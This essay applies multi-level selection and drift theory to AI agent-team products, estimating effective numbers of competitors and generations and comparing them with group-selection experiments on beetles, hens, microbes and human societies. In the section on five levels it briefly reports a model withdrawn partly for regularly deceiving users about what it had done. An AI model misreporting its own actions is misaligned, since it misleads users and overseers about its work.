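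When agents within groups also compete, chance can play a much larger role than the total number of agents suggests. *Quantifying random drift in a multi-level selection model* (Geurts, 2024) starts from earlier findings that selection at several levels substantially lowers a population's effective size. Geurts used Price's equation to separate drift within groups from drift among them in a model based on Traulsen and Nowak's, and then varied the number of groups. The method described the changes due to drift well, but it could not fully explain how they altered a mutant's chance of taking over. No simple formula therefore converts a count of agents and teams into a single effective number when selection acts on both.

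## How many AI collectives compete, and for how many generations

Weighing selection against chance requires knowing how many groups compete and how many generations pass. For AI collectives, both numbers depend on what one counts. A company that sells agent teams is one competitor, but it may offer several products, update each every few days and have thousands of customers who write their own instructions for the agents. Each customer's team may run many times a day.

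### Five levels

In the Moran process, a copy of one group replaces another group, which makes sense only if the groups compete for the same limited resource. It must also be clear when a group begins and ends, and what a new group inherits from an old one. The table shows whether these conditions hold at five levels.

| Level | Birth | Death | What passes on | What the units compete for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
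| Developer | Founders start a company, often after working at another | The company closes, or another absorbs it | Working habits and know-how | Money, chips, staff and customers |
| Multi-agent product | A company builds a new product on an existing pattern | The maker withdraws it | The way agents divide and check work | Customers with the same kind of job |
| Product version | The maker prepares an update | The maker retires or scraps it | Nearly everything in the previous version | The maker's decision about what to release |
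| Customer configuration | A customer copies a template or an instruction file | The customer deletes or abandons it | Roles, rules and permissions | One customer's jobs, or the chance of being copied |
| Single team run | A lead agent starts a team | The session ends | The model and files it started from | Usually nothing |

Inheritance is weakest among developers, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about corporations. It is nearly perfect among versions, but customers seldom choose between versions because the maker usually replaces the old one for everybody. Some versions never reach customers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Although this was the loss of a single model, any design for a collective that worked only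 with that model would have disappeared too.

There are many customer configurations, but most of them don't compete with one another. For example, OpenAI's Presence product lets businesses set up agents for customers and staff. OpenAI says each deployment starts with one job, and the business decides what the agent may do. An agent that settles billing disputes for a phone company doesn't take work from one that handles a bank's IT requests.

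They could still compete to be copied. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* mentions ready-made templates for finance, sales and marketing, and a template that works well may have many descendants. Programmers also keep standing instructions for agents in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that these conventions had emerged from nothing. Such a file can outlast the product it was written for. In *Introducing Grok Build*, the launch page for a rival coding tool, xAI promises that a customer's existing AGENTS.md file and plugins will work without changes.

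Team runs are the most numerous units, but a thousand runs from the same model and files are all copies of one design. Some runs take nothing from earlier teams. Agent Swarm, a product of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has no predefined roles. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes how the model decides when to split up a job, which agents to create and what to delegate to them. If one run finds an excellent division of labour, the next run will not inherit it unless someone saves it or uses it to train the model.

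### The products of late 2026

The best-known developers launched most of their multi-agent products within the past year.

| Product | Maker | Launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Google | November 2025 | |
| Agent Swarm | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | Major upgrade on 20 April; now runs on the Kimi K3 model |
| Agent teams in Claude Code | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | Claude Code gained deeper plugins on 1 October |
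| Grok Build | SpaceX | Early beta by July 2026 | Source code public on 15 July; merged with Cursor on 30 November |
| Cursor Projects | Cursor, owned by SpaceX | 10 September 2026 | Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November |
| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026 | |
| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Reached the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December |

Several of these are clearly teams. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* gives a limit of 300 parallel agents, up from 100 at launch. Grok Build splits large tasks among specialised agents that work in parallel. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, Cursor Projects has a coordinator that plans the work, delegates it and shares information across agents.

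Others are borderline. Google's Antigravity lets one person manage several agents, but those agents need not succeed or fail together. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a personal agent, but it is a team of at least two. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) explains that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps to stop Muse from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes each dot as a single assistant, so a strict count might leave Dots out.

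Including the borderline cases, there were seven products at the end of September and six after Cursor and Grok Build merged. The six don't all compete with one another. Claude Code, Grok Build and Antigravity are mainly for programmers. Muse and Dots are personal assistants, and *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treats them as direct rivals. Moonshot AI recommends Agent Swarm for large searches and batches of similar jobs. A design for dividing up programming work therefore has only two close rivals on this list.

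Counting coding products more broadly gives a much larger number. Amplifying's *Grok Build* places Grok Build 41st in an index of 47 coding agents. At least two of the smaller products, Mistral's Vibe Code and Factory's Droid, can also run subagents. A small company can build an agent team without being at the frontier, by writing the surrounding software and renting the model.

### Shares of which market?

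A plain count gives a product with a handful of users the same weight as the market leader. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each competitor's share and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum is the market-share number, which is the number of equal-sized rivals that would be equally concentrated:

market-share number = 1 / Σ s²

Here s is each product's share as a fraction. If products A to E have shares of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.275. The market-share number is 1/0.275, or about 3.6, so these five products are as concentrated as 3.6 equal ones.

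The most recent public figures are for coding. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that carry an agent's mark on the public part of the code-hosting site GitHub. In the latest week, dated 23 November 2026, Claude Code had about 1.9 million, OpenAI's Codex 286,000 and Cursor 107,000. Claude Code had 82% of the total for the six agents in the series, and the market-share number was only 1.4. It was 2.1 in the June data from the same series, published in Amplifying's *Coding Agents*.

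Other measures of the same industry give quite different results.

| What the shares measure | Largest share | Market-share number |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pull requests, one week in November 2026 | Claude Code, 82% | 1.4 |
| Marked pull requests, one week in June 2026 | Claude Code, 66% | 2.1 |
| Pull requests that agents opened themselves, all time | Codex, 39% | 3.5 |
| Commits (saved changes) credited to agents, early 2026 | Claude Code, 50% | Between 2 and 4 |
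| Yearly revenue of four coding products | Cursor, 50% | 2.7 |

The fourth row uses the census of repositories, which credits Claude Code with 886,122 of 1,772,677 commits, or about half. That share alone puts the effective number of competitors between 2 and 4. It would be 2 if a single rival had the other half, and it would approach 4 if the other half were split among many tiny rivals.

The revenue row is rougher. Amplifying divides each product's revenue by its visible output, and reversing that calculation gives about $4.0 billion a year for Cursor, $2.4 billion for Claude Code, $1.0 billion for Replit and $0.5 billion for Devin. Replit's figure is a target, Claude Code's may be out of date, and Codex is missing. Cursor's figure is plausible, since *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), puts its revenue at $608 million in the seven weeks after SpaceX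 bought it, or about $4.6 billion a year at that rate.

Cursor can lead in revenue and have only 5% of the marked pull requests because most of its work leaves no public mark. People edit code with its help and save the result under their own names. The public counts also miss work in private repositories, which includes much of what businesses do with GitHub's Copilot, and they probably contain errors. The count for Google's coding agent Jules fell from 56,720 pull requests a week in June to 9 in November, which looks more like a failure to detect its pull requests than a collapse in use. Still, restoring the June figures for Jules and Copilot would raise November's market-share number only to 1.5.

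None of these figures covers Muse or Dots, and none is limited to teams. A pull request from Claude Code, for example, may be the work of a single agent. Still, the figures suggest that counting six products, let alone 47, overstates how evenly customers spread their work.

### Products that depend on the same model

Market shares also overstate the number of independent competitors if several products run on the same model. Suppose that products A, C and E, with shares of 40%, 20% and 5%, use one model and always gain or lose customers together. They count as a single competitor with 65%. The squares of 65%, 25% and 10% add up to 0.495, so the market-share number falls from 3.6 to 2.0.

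Products rarely move in perfect step. A more general formula uses the correlation between the fortunes of each pair of products, ρ, which is 1 for a pair that always moves together and 0 for an unrelated pair:

market-share number = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ sⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The sums include each product paired with itself, for which ρ is 1. If the correlation among A, C and E is 0.5, the total is 0.385 and the effective number of competitors is 2.6. Even a moderate dependence on one model can make the effective number about a quarter lower than the apparent number.

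Most products in the list of launches run mainly on their makers' own models, so they depend less on one another than independent coding tools do. Grok Build is a partial exception, since AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists support for models from Anthropic and Google and for several models that anyone can download. An improvement in Claude could therefore help both Claude Code and Grok Build. If Cursor's customers had used only Claude in November, and Cursor's success had tracked Claude Code's exactly, the market-share number for that week would have been 1.3.

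A product can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how it organises its agents. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that OpenAI planned to remove its models from Cursor's standard menu on 12 November, after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI later extended access without announcing a new end date. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. Had Cursor collapsed after losing OpenAI's models, its way of dividing up work might have disappeared too, although that design played no part in OpenAI's decision.

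Models from different companies are not fully independent either. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which can transfer some of the second model's abilities without access to its internal settings. According to IDC, Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok. Teams running on the two companies' models might therefore make some of the same mistakes, even though the products look unrelated.

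Such overlap is common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is a reason not to assume that ρ is zero, but it doesn't give a value for ρ, because it measures agreement on answers rather than whether products gain and lose customers together.

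### Why shares do not measure drift

The market-share number describes how customers divide their work at one time. Drift depends on something else, how unevenly groups leave successors. For a population of constant size, in which groups leave one successor on average, population geneticists use this formula:

Ne = (N − 1) / V

N is the census number and V is the variance in the number of successors per group, counting a surviving group as its own successor. If one of five products founds the whole next generation, the numbers of successors are 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their squared distances from the average of one are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so V is 20/5 = 4 and Ne is (N − 1)/V = 4/4 = 1. Ne is 1 even if the five products had equal market shares, which would make the market-share number 5.

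The lottery among six groups gives a less extreme case. In each round, three collectives leave two successors each and three leave none, so V is 1 and Ne is 5. For a design that makes up half the population, the formula predicts a typical change in share of √(0.25/5), or 22 percentage points, which matches the earlier result.

If every group leaves exactly one successor, V is zero and there is no drift. This could happen in a very concentrated market, for example if Claude Code handled most of the visible coding work while each of its smaller rivals survived and kept its own design.

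The two numbers agree in one special case, when the people who build the next N products each choose a parent at random with probability equal to the parent's market share. The expected value of V is then (N − 1) × Σ s², so Ne is 1/Σ s², the market-share number. For products A to E, the expected value of V is 4 × 0.275 = 1.1 and Ne is 4/1.1 = 3.6.

This might be roughly right if developers tend to imitate whatever they use at work. But they can also copy a small product because its code is easy to obtain. SpaceX released Grok Build's source code in July under a licence that lets anyone modify it. Ten start-ups could have built on that code a few months later, before the merger with Cursor, even if Grok Build had few customers. Ne would then have been close to 1, regardless of market shares.

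Only the part of V unrelated to heritable traits counts as drift. If three products leave two successors each because their agents check one another's work, and three leave none because theirs don't, V is 1, as in the lottery. But the cause is selection, so putting this V into the formula would give a misleading Ne of 5. Real outcomes probably reflect both selection and chance. When Anthropic launched agent teams alongside its Claude Opus 4.6 model, no independent evaluation had confirmed that such tools reliably outperformed a single developer, according to TagTeam's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots*. Early customers could therefore hardly have chosen among team designs based on proven quality.

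The formula also shows how a large population of customer configurations could behave like a small one. Suppose 10,000 configurations all descend from 20 templates in the previous generation, each copied 500 times, while the other 9,980 configurations in that generation leave no successors. V is 499, and Ne is 9,999/499, or about 20. If customers picked those templates because they appeared at the top of a menu, the contest would be nearly as random as one among 20 configurations. If customers instead picked them because they worked, most of the variance would come from selection.

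The formula for Ne compares a population with one in which all groups are replaced at once, each new group copying a parent picked at random. In the Moran process, groups are replaced one at a time, which produces about twice as much drift per generation for the same number of groups. One should therefore double Ne before comparing it with the earlier figures for a better design's chance of taking over. An Ne of 3 corresponds to about six groups in the Moran process.

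### Upgrades, mergers and bankruptcies

Release numbers can make evolution look faster than it is. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.287 by 1 October 2026, and Agent Swarm has run on three successive models since January. But each is still one product, and updating it did not in itself replace a rival.

When a product gains customers, it grows but does not reproduce, and the same is true when an upgrade replaces the old version for everyone. Claude Code's marked pull requests rose about a hundredfold, from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million a week in November 2026, without creating another product. Claude Code also overtook Codex without either product dying. Codex had more than ten times as many marked pull requests as Claude Code in September 2025 and less than a sixth as many in November 2026.

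Two versions of a product can become separate competitors if people keep using both. According to Amplifying's index, OpenCode, another coding agent, added a way to upgrade from its first version to its second in October 2026. While both remain in use, customers can choose between them, and a developer could build new products from either. Grok Build offers a clearer possible case of reproduction because its source code is public. An outside programmer can copy all of it, change how the agents share work and release the result. SpaceX does not accept outside contributions to the original, so the two versions could develop separately.

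Whether Cursor or Grok Build survived their merger depends on which trait one tracks. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that Cursor lost its name but kept its agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it works. That harness now also runs Grok Build's terminal tool, which people operate by typing commands. Grok Build is therefore the survivor if one tracks brand names, but Cursor is the survivor if one tracks harnesses, because Grok Build's own harness remains only in the public code and any copies of it.

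Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that Cursor helped to train the model that became Grok Build's default in July. Cursor had therefore contributed to Grok Build a month before SpaceX completed the purchase and five months before the brands merged. A count of parents and offspring would miss this if it gave each product only one parent.

Bankruptcy may not end an AI service either. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service would keep running, and user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Character.AI is not an agent team, but an agent team could also be sold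 in a bankruptcy and keep running.

Character.AI's bankruptcy looks like a death if the units are companies, but if they are products, the platform has survived under a new owner and has not reproduced. The new owner might later replace the models and characters, which would end the original design even under the same name. For questions about how agents work together, it is most useful to count a death when nobody uses or copies a collective's way of working any longer, whatever happens to the company.

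By this rule, turnover among the products in the list of launches has been very low. Seven products appeared or gained team features between November 2025 and September 2026, and one of them stopped being a separate product when it merged in November. Muse and Dots were additions and replaced nothing. Counting the merger as a full replacement gives 1/7 of a collective generation in about a year, so a whole generation would take about seven years at that pace. If the merger instead counts as the end of a product with no successor, there have been no completed replacements.

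The coding market as a whole may turn over faster, because small products are easier to start and abandon. If new agents replaced a quarter of the 47 coding agents every year, a generation would take four years. Even then, four generations would take until 2042, long enough for new models to undo a team design's early advantage.

### Many candidates inside one company

A developer can compare team designs through automated search instead of waiting for the market to do it. Software proposes a design, tests it and uses the results to propose another. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a language model write new agent designs as code. Some designs used several agents that criticised and improved one another's answers. Each search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, and the model could consult an archive of earlier designs when writing a new one.

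The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system behind one of Boudry's examples, produced 80 new coding agents in one experiment. These were individual agents, though the same method could vary a team's roles and rules. Both searches took days or weeks rather than years, and compared far more designs than the market for agent teams offers at any one time.

These populations number in the dozens, however, and some of the designs differ only slightly. Each population also descends from a small set of starting designs, or from just one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Archived designs remain available, so none has to be replaced, and turnover is a poor measure of generations. A better measure is the number of parent-to-child steps from the first design to the final one. In a search with 80 new agents, that number could be anywhere from 1 to 80.

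Such a search is breeding rather than market selection, because the developer chooses the score that determines which designs produce successors. That score is usually success on a fixed set of tasks, so a team could score well even if customers would find it slow or expensive.

### Estimates by level

The ranges below combine the published counts with assumptions, which are marked in the last column. They are rough estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten.

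| Level | Competing units | Collective generations a year | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 at the frontier; about 12 with smaller coding companies | 0 to 0.15 | Absorbing a rival counts as one replacement in the upper figure |
| Multi-agent products | 6, with 1 to 3 in each market; up to 47 coding agents | 0 to 0.15 at the frontier; perhaps 0.25 in coding | The figure for coding is a guess; some of the 47 may not support teams |
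| Product versions | 1 to 3 in use per product, from a much larger number of releases | Near 0 if upgrades are growth; dozens if each release is a birth | Makers retire most old versions quickly |
| Customer configurations | 10,000 to 1 million, but Ne could be as low as 20 | 0.5 to 4 | Files last from three months to two years; most new ones may copy a few templates |
| Single team runs | 19,000 to 190,000 a week in public Claude Code projects | Hundreds | Teams produce 1% to 10% of marked pull requests, one per run; runs last less than a day |
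| Designs in one automated search | 25 to 80 in the published examples | Not comparable, since designs stay in the archive | Companies may run larger searches privately |

The lower figure for configurations, 10,000, is cautious. The census of repositories found work by GitHub's Copilot agent in 85,739 projects, so 10,000 configurations would mean that about one such project in nine has its own team instructions. Private projects and other products could make the true number far larger.

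Small numbers are least certain to be a problem at the level of configurations. If most customers adapt the maker's default, even a million configurations would inherit hardly anything from one another. If customers share their files publicly and copy the ones that work, there could be thousands of real competitors even while the number of products stays at six.

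## What selection among groups has achieved in beetles, microbes, societies and firms

Biologists have produced large changes by selecting among a few dozen groups for fewer than ten generations. That number of groups is comparable to the 47 coding agents now on the market. But in these experiments one person decided which groups reproduced and applied the same rule every time. Human societies and firms resemble AI products more closely in that they compete without an experimenter.

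### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade began the laboratory study of group selection in the 1970s with flour beetles, which live and breed in flour and are easy to keep in small containers. In *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), and in a longer paper a year later, he founded each population with 16 adults and counted its adults after 37 days. He kept 48 populations in each of four treatments, which differed in how he chose the parents of the next 48:

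- **High:** He divided the largest population into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, then did the same with the next largest, until he had 48.
- **Low:** He followed the same procedure but started with the smallest population.
- **Random:** He picked the parent populations by chance.
- **No selection among groups:** Every population founded exactly one successor.

After nine rounds, populations in the high treatment averaged 178 adults and those in the low treatment 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The gap opened within three or four rounds. In the treatment where every population left one successor, the average fell from more than 200 adults to about 50.

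The high populations therefore did not grow. Selection among groups pushed their size up in every round, but its main effect was to prevent most of the decline that happened without it. Someone looking only at the high populations would have seen little change and might have concluded that selection was weak.

The decline came from selection among beetles within each population. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* attributes the evolution of population size in flour beetles to larvae eating eggs, a behavior that is partly genetic. A larva that eats eggs gains food and removes future rivals, but its population ends up smaller.

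The random treatment matters because Wade's method left so few parent populations that chance alone could have changed the beetles considerably. A population of 200 beetles can found 12 new ones, so four such populations can found all 48, and the other 44 leave no successors. The variance in successors, V, is then 11, so the drift effective number, (N − 1)/V, is 47/11, or about 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* reports that Wade's group selection produced a response beyond those of random choice and individual selection, even when group and individual selection favoured the same trait.

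Strong selection explains why 48 groups were enough. If population sizes follow a bell curve, the largest four of 48 average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier example of AI products, where agents' checking had a correlation of 0.2 with success, the most successful of five products checked only 0.23 standard deviations more than average. Choosing the top four of 48 products by success would raise this only to 0.36. Most of the difference between the beetles and the products therefore comes from how closely reproduction follows the trait. Wade selected populations by their size, whereas many things besides checking affect whether an AI product survives.

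### How few groups can be enough

Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, obtained a response with far fewer groups. Each population in his 1985 experiment consisted of 16 small *Arabidopsis* plants in a dish, and each treatment had nine populations (Goodnight 2005, *Multilevel selection*). He measured the plants' leaf area, kept the three populations with the highest or lowest average, and used each to found three new ones. In control treatments he chose the three survivors at random.

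Goodnight also selected individual plants within the populations, for larger leaves, for smaller leaves or at random. Combining the two kinds of selection gave nine treatments. In some, selection among populations favoured small leaves while selection within them favoured large ones, which made small leaves resemble an altruistic trait. In others, both favoured the same leaf size. Because he had all the combinations, he could measure the effect of selection among groups even where he was also selecting individuals.

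The best three of nine populations average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. With a heritability of one half and fresh variation in each generation, the trait should rise by about 2.0 standard deviations over four generations, while the typical random change is about 0.7. The trait would end up lower than it started less than 1% of the time, compared with more than a third of the time in the earlier example of five AI products with weak selection.

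Breeders have also selected among only six groups. Katz and Enfield, in *Response to selection for increased pupa weight in Tribolium castaneum*, divided some of their beetle populations into six lines, each with four male and eight female parents. In one design, they selected for heavy pupae within each line for three generations and then chose the best two lines. The best two of six are on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing among six groups can be nearly as selective as choosing among nine, though it leaves less variety for later rounds.

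All twelve studies or sets of studies in Goodnight's table of laboratory experiments detected a significant response to selection among groups. The responses were also larger than classical theory would suggest, and Goodnight discusses two explanations. First, early models usually assumed that individuals from the successful groups were mixed before new groups formed, which would erase differences between groups. Wade kept each parent population's beetles together, so differences could build up over several generations. Second, early models assumed that each individual contributes a fixed amount to the group, but much of what a real group does depends on how its members affect one another.

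Goodnight tested the second explanation by keeping two species of flour beetle together and selecting whole communities. He selected on four traits, each species' population size and emigration rate. For each trait, one treatment selected for higher values and another for lower values, and he ran each of the eight treatments twice. The communities responded to selection on all four traits.

He then separated the species. When each species lived alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he paired a selected species with unselected beetles of the other species, the difference in emigration returned but the difference in population size did not. The difference in population size therefore appeared only when the two species had evolved together.

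An agent team could have the same property. For example, a reviewer's instructions might work well because the lead agent always describes how it tested its changes. A rival who copied only those instructions might gain nothing, while one who copied the whole team would get the benefit. Software developers often borrow single parts, which would then pass on less of a team's success than the accuracy of the copying suggests.

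The response to selection among groups depends on heritability, as in the breeder's equation. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* describes this response as directly proportional to population heritability, a measure of genetic differences between populations. Goodnight adds that population heritability can differ from heritability among individuals. If groups pass on their differences more faithfully than individuals do, altruism can evolve even against stronger selection for selfishness.

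The record of success is probably less complete than Goodnight's table suggests. Bashey and Lively (2009) selected among groups of nematodes, which are small worms, and found a significant response in only one of three experiments. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, narrowed 2,950 articles to 280 studies that measured selection at more than one level. They excluded articles that described group selection only as a possible explanation, and they acknowledge that journals favour positive results. They count a study as "support" if it measured selection at several levels, even if selection among individuals was stronger. The 280 studies show that selection among groups can be detected in many organisms, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a new attempt is to succeed.

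### Muir's hens

Egg-laying hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, applied selection among groups to this commercial problem. In an experiment that began in 1982, he put the daughters of each cock together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

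Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. The average hen survived 348 days of the year, up from 169, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Hens also laid an egg on 68% of days, up from 52%. Most of the gain in eggs came from better survival, which alone would have raised the total to about 181 (348 × 0.52), compared with about 115 (169 × 0.68) from more frequent laying alone.

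Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, while the rate of laying continued to rise by about four percentage points per generation. The continued rise in laying is a clearer case of directional selection. The early improvement in survival shows how much a single generation of selection can change a trait when the original population contains large heritable differences. Survival also had less room to keep improving, since mortality cannot fall below zero.

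Muir compared the selected hens with an unselected line kept one to a cage, where no other bird could peck them. In the sixth generation, 9.1% of the unselected hens died in a year, and the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages. Unselected hens in shared cages would have been a better control for changes in care or climate. But such changes would have had to lower the death rate in shared cages by almost 60 percentage points to explain the result without selection.

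Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce egg production. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and lay more partly by harming the others. The biologist David Sloan Wilson writes in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* that selecting the best hen in each cage reduced egg production, while selecting the best cages raised it by 160% in six generations.

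Some biologists object that this is kin selection, because the hens in a cage were sisters. Wilson replies that they were sisters under both methods, so kinship cannot explain why the results differed. He adds that housing sisters together did help, because grouping aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful hens in others gave the breeder larger differences between cages to select on.

An operator who scores each model in a mixed team separately could repeat the egg breeder's mistake by favouring a model that finishes the most tasks because it leaves the difficult ones to the others. Tiokhin and colleagues make a similar argument about scientists, whose publication records rarely show the help they give their peers.

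### Selecting whole microbial communities

In *Artificial ecosystem selection* (2000), William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias tried to select communities that contained hundreds of species. In the soil experiment, which Wilson describes in his essay for ProSocial World, they sterilised the soil in small flowerpots, added six grams of living soil from one thoroughly blended source to each, and planted *Arabidopsis*. They weighed the grown plants, then used the soil from under the largest to start the next round of pots in one line and the soil from under the smallest to start the next round in another.

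The microbes in different pots were almost identical at first but soon diverged, and some pots developed a visible layer of algae. The plants in the two lines also diverged over several rounds, which Wilson considers proof that the differences between soil communities were heritable.

Divergence alone is weaker evidence than that, because any two lines with few parents will drift apart. By chance alone, the line selected for large plants would end up with larger plants half the time, and four independent pairs would all diverge in the intended direction 1 time in 16. Large differences and steady movement over many rounds make chance a less likely explanation, but the best check is to include several lines with randomly chosen parents, as in Wade's and Goodnight's experiments. Random lines also reveal changes caused by repeatedly moving microbes to fresh soil, which may favour some species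 whatever the experimenter selects.

Later research found several ways community selection can stall. Li Xie, Alex Yuan and Wenying Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, simulated communities of two species whose joint product reduced the growth of one or both. They repeatedly chose the most productive communities and divided each into new ones. Cells that contributed nothing could grow faster and take over, and one species could crowd out the other. Some communities were also more productive because of how much of each species they happened to receive, an advantage they could not pass on.

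Noise of this kind can greatly reduce the response to selection. Suppose a researcher measures ten communities and chooses the best. Its score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If half of the variance in scores comes from measurement errors and chance differences at founding, the community's lasting advantage is only about 0.77. If its descendants keep half of that, the next generation improves by 0.38, a quarter of the winner's measured advantage. Testing 100 communities would raise this improvement only to about 0.63. Halving the noise would also help, and might cost less than running ten times as many communities.

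Xie, Yuan and Shou found that selection worked better when the experimenter reduced the random differences in how much of each species new communities received. Letting some communities below the very top reproduce also helped, since one of them might have better microbes but a less lucky start. AI developers face a similar choice when they compare team designs. If they keep only the highest scorer from a short test, they may discard a better design. Keeping the best five would let them test those designs again on new tasks.

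The timing of selection can matter as much as the number of communities. In *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, Robyn Wright, Matthew Gibson and Joseph Christie-Oleza (2019) selected communities of marine microbes for their ability to break down chitin, the material in crab shells. They succeeded only by repeatedly adjusting how long the communities grew between transfers. Bacteria that produce the necessary enzymes dominated at first, but they were soon replaced by cheaters that benefited from the enzymes without making them, and by organisms that ate the bacteria. If the researchers waited too long, the community they transferred no longer broke down chitin well.

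Experimenters can compensate for poor inheritance by rebuilding the communities deliberately. In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* (2024), Flor Arias-Sánchez and colleagues began with 29 random combinations of four bacterial species. After each four-day round, they kept the ten combinations that broke down an industrial pollutant best and assembled 29 similar ones, with equal amounts of each species. After 18 rounds, the best community outperformed the best one from the first round.

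Most of the species had hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from finding better combinations. Some successful communities included species that contributed nothing. Selection on teams of existing AI models could work the same way. It might find a good mixture within 18 rounds without improving any of the models, and the winning team might still include an unnecessary agent.

Much longer selection can produce new structures. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers selected yeast for larger groups. After 600 rounds, the single-celled yeast had evolved into clusters visible to the naked eye. Yudkowsky thought corporations had too few generations to achieve this sort of cumulative change, and current AI products have not completed even one.

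### Group extinction in New Guinea

Human societies turn over much more slowly than laboratory beetle populations, and nobody chooses which ones survive. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of local groups in New Guinea, where warfare was common, to estimate how quickly selection among groups could spread a custom that helps the group.

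Among the Mae Enga, 5 of 14 groups went extinct in 50 years, and among the people of the Tor region, 4 of 26 did so in 40 years. These are rates of 18% and 10% per 25-year generation. The highest estimate, 31%, came from a single extinction in ten years among as few as eight groups, so one chance event could have doubled it or reduced it to zero.

Most members of a defeated group usually survived and went to live with relatives or allies elsewhere. They could carry their old customs into other groups, but those who adopted the local way of life would not have reduced the differences between groups much. New groups typically formed when an existing one divided, which helped customs pass from a parent group to its offspring.

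Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that one beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by group extinction. A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose 10% of groups without the custom die out each human generation, groups with it never do, and surviving groups of both kinds are equally likely to replace the lost ones. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. For the custom to spread from 10% to 90% of groups, this ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years. If 20% of the groups without the custom die out each generation, it takes about 500 years.

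These assumptions are favourable, because only groups without the custom die out. If 10% of those groups and 5% of the groups with the custom die out per generation, the time increases to about 2,000 years. The custom could also stop spreading if one of the first groups to adopt it is defeated by bad luck, as can happen with any new type in a small population.

The 1,000-year process takes only about two collective generations, the measure that applies to AI collectives. Only a tenth of the groups without the custom are replaced every 25 years, so the replacements over the whole period add up to about twice the number of groups. If AI products went through one collective generation every seven years, the highest estimate from their recent history, a design could spread to the same extent in about 15 years. But this would require that every failed product failed because it lacked the design,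 and that there were enough products for luck to average out.

### Copying successful groups

The usual reply to these long estimates is that a custom can spread without groups dying, because people can see that a neighbouring group is richer, safer or better organised and copy it. Boyd and Richerson developed this reply themselves in *Group beneficial norms can spread rapidly in a structured population* (2002). In their model, people sometimes imitate successful members of neighbouring groups. Once a good custom is common in one group, that group's members do better than their neighbours. The neighbours begin to adopt the custom, and their group in turn becomes a model for others.

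If a tenth of the groups without a custom copied it every year, it would spread from 10% to 90% of groups in about 21 years, compared with about 1,000 years in the example with extinction. Copying also lets a group combine customs that began in different places, such as one neighbour's rule for sharing food and another's method of settling disputes, without waiting for either neighbour to defeat the rest.

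AI companies can copy even faster, because they can read a rival's public instructions or try its product within hours of release. As with the checking routine described earlier, a successful design could therefore spread to all six products without any of them leaving the market. This supports the view that a few collectives can be enough for a design to spread, but it is weaker evidence that selection among them built the design.

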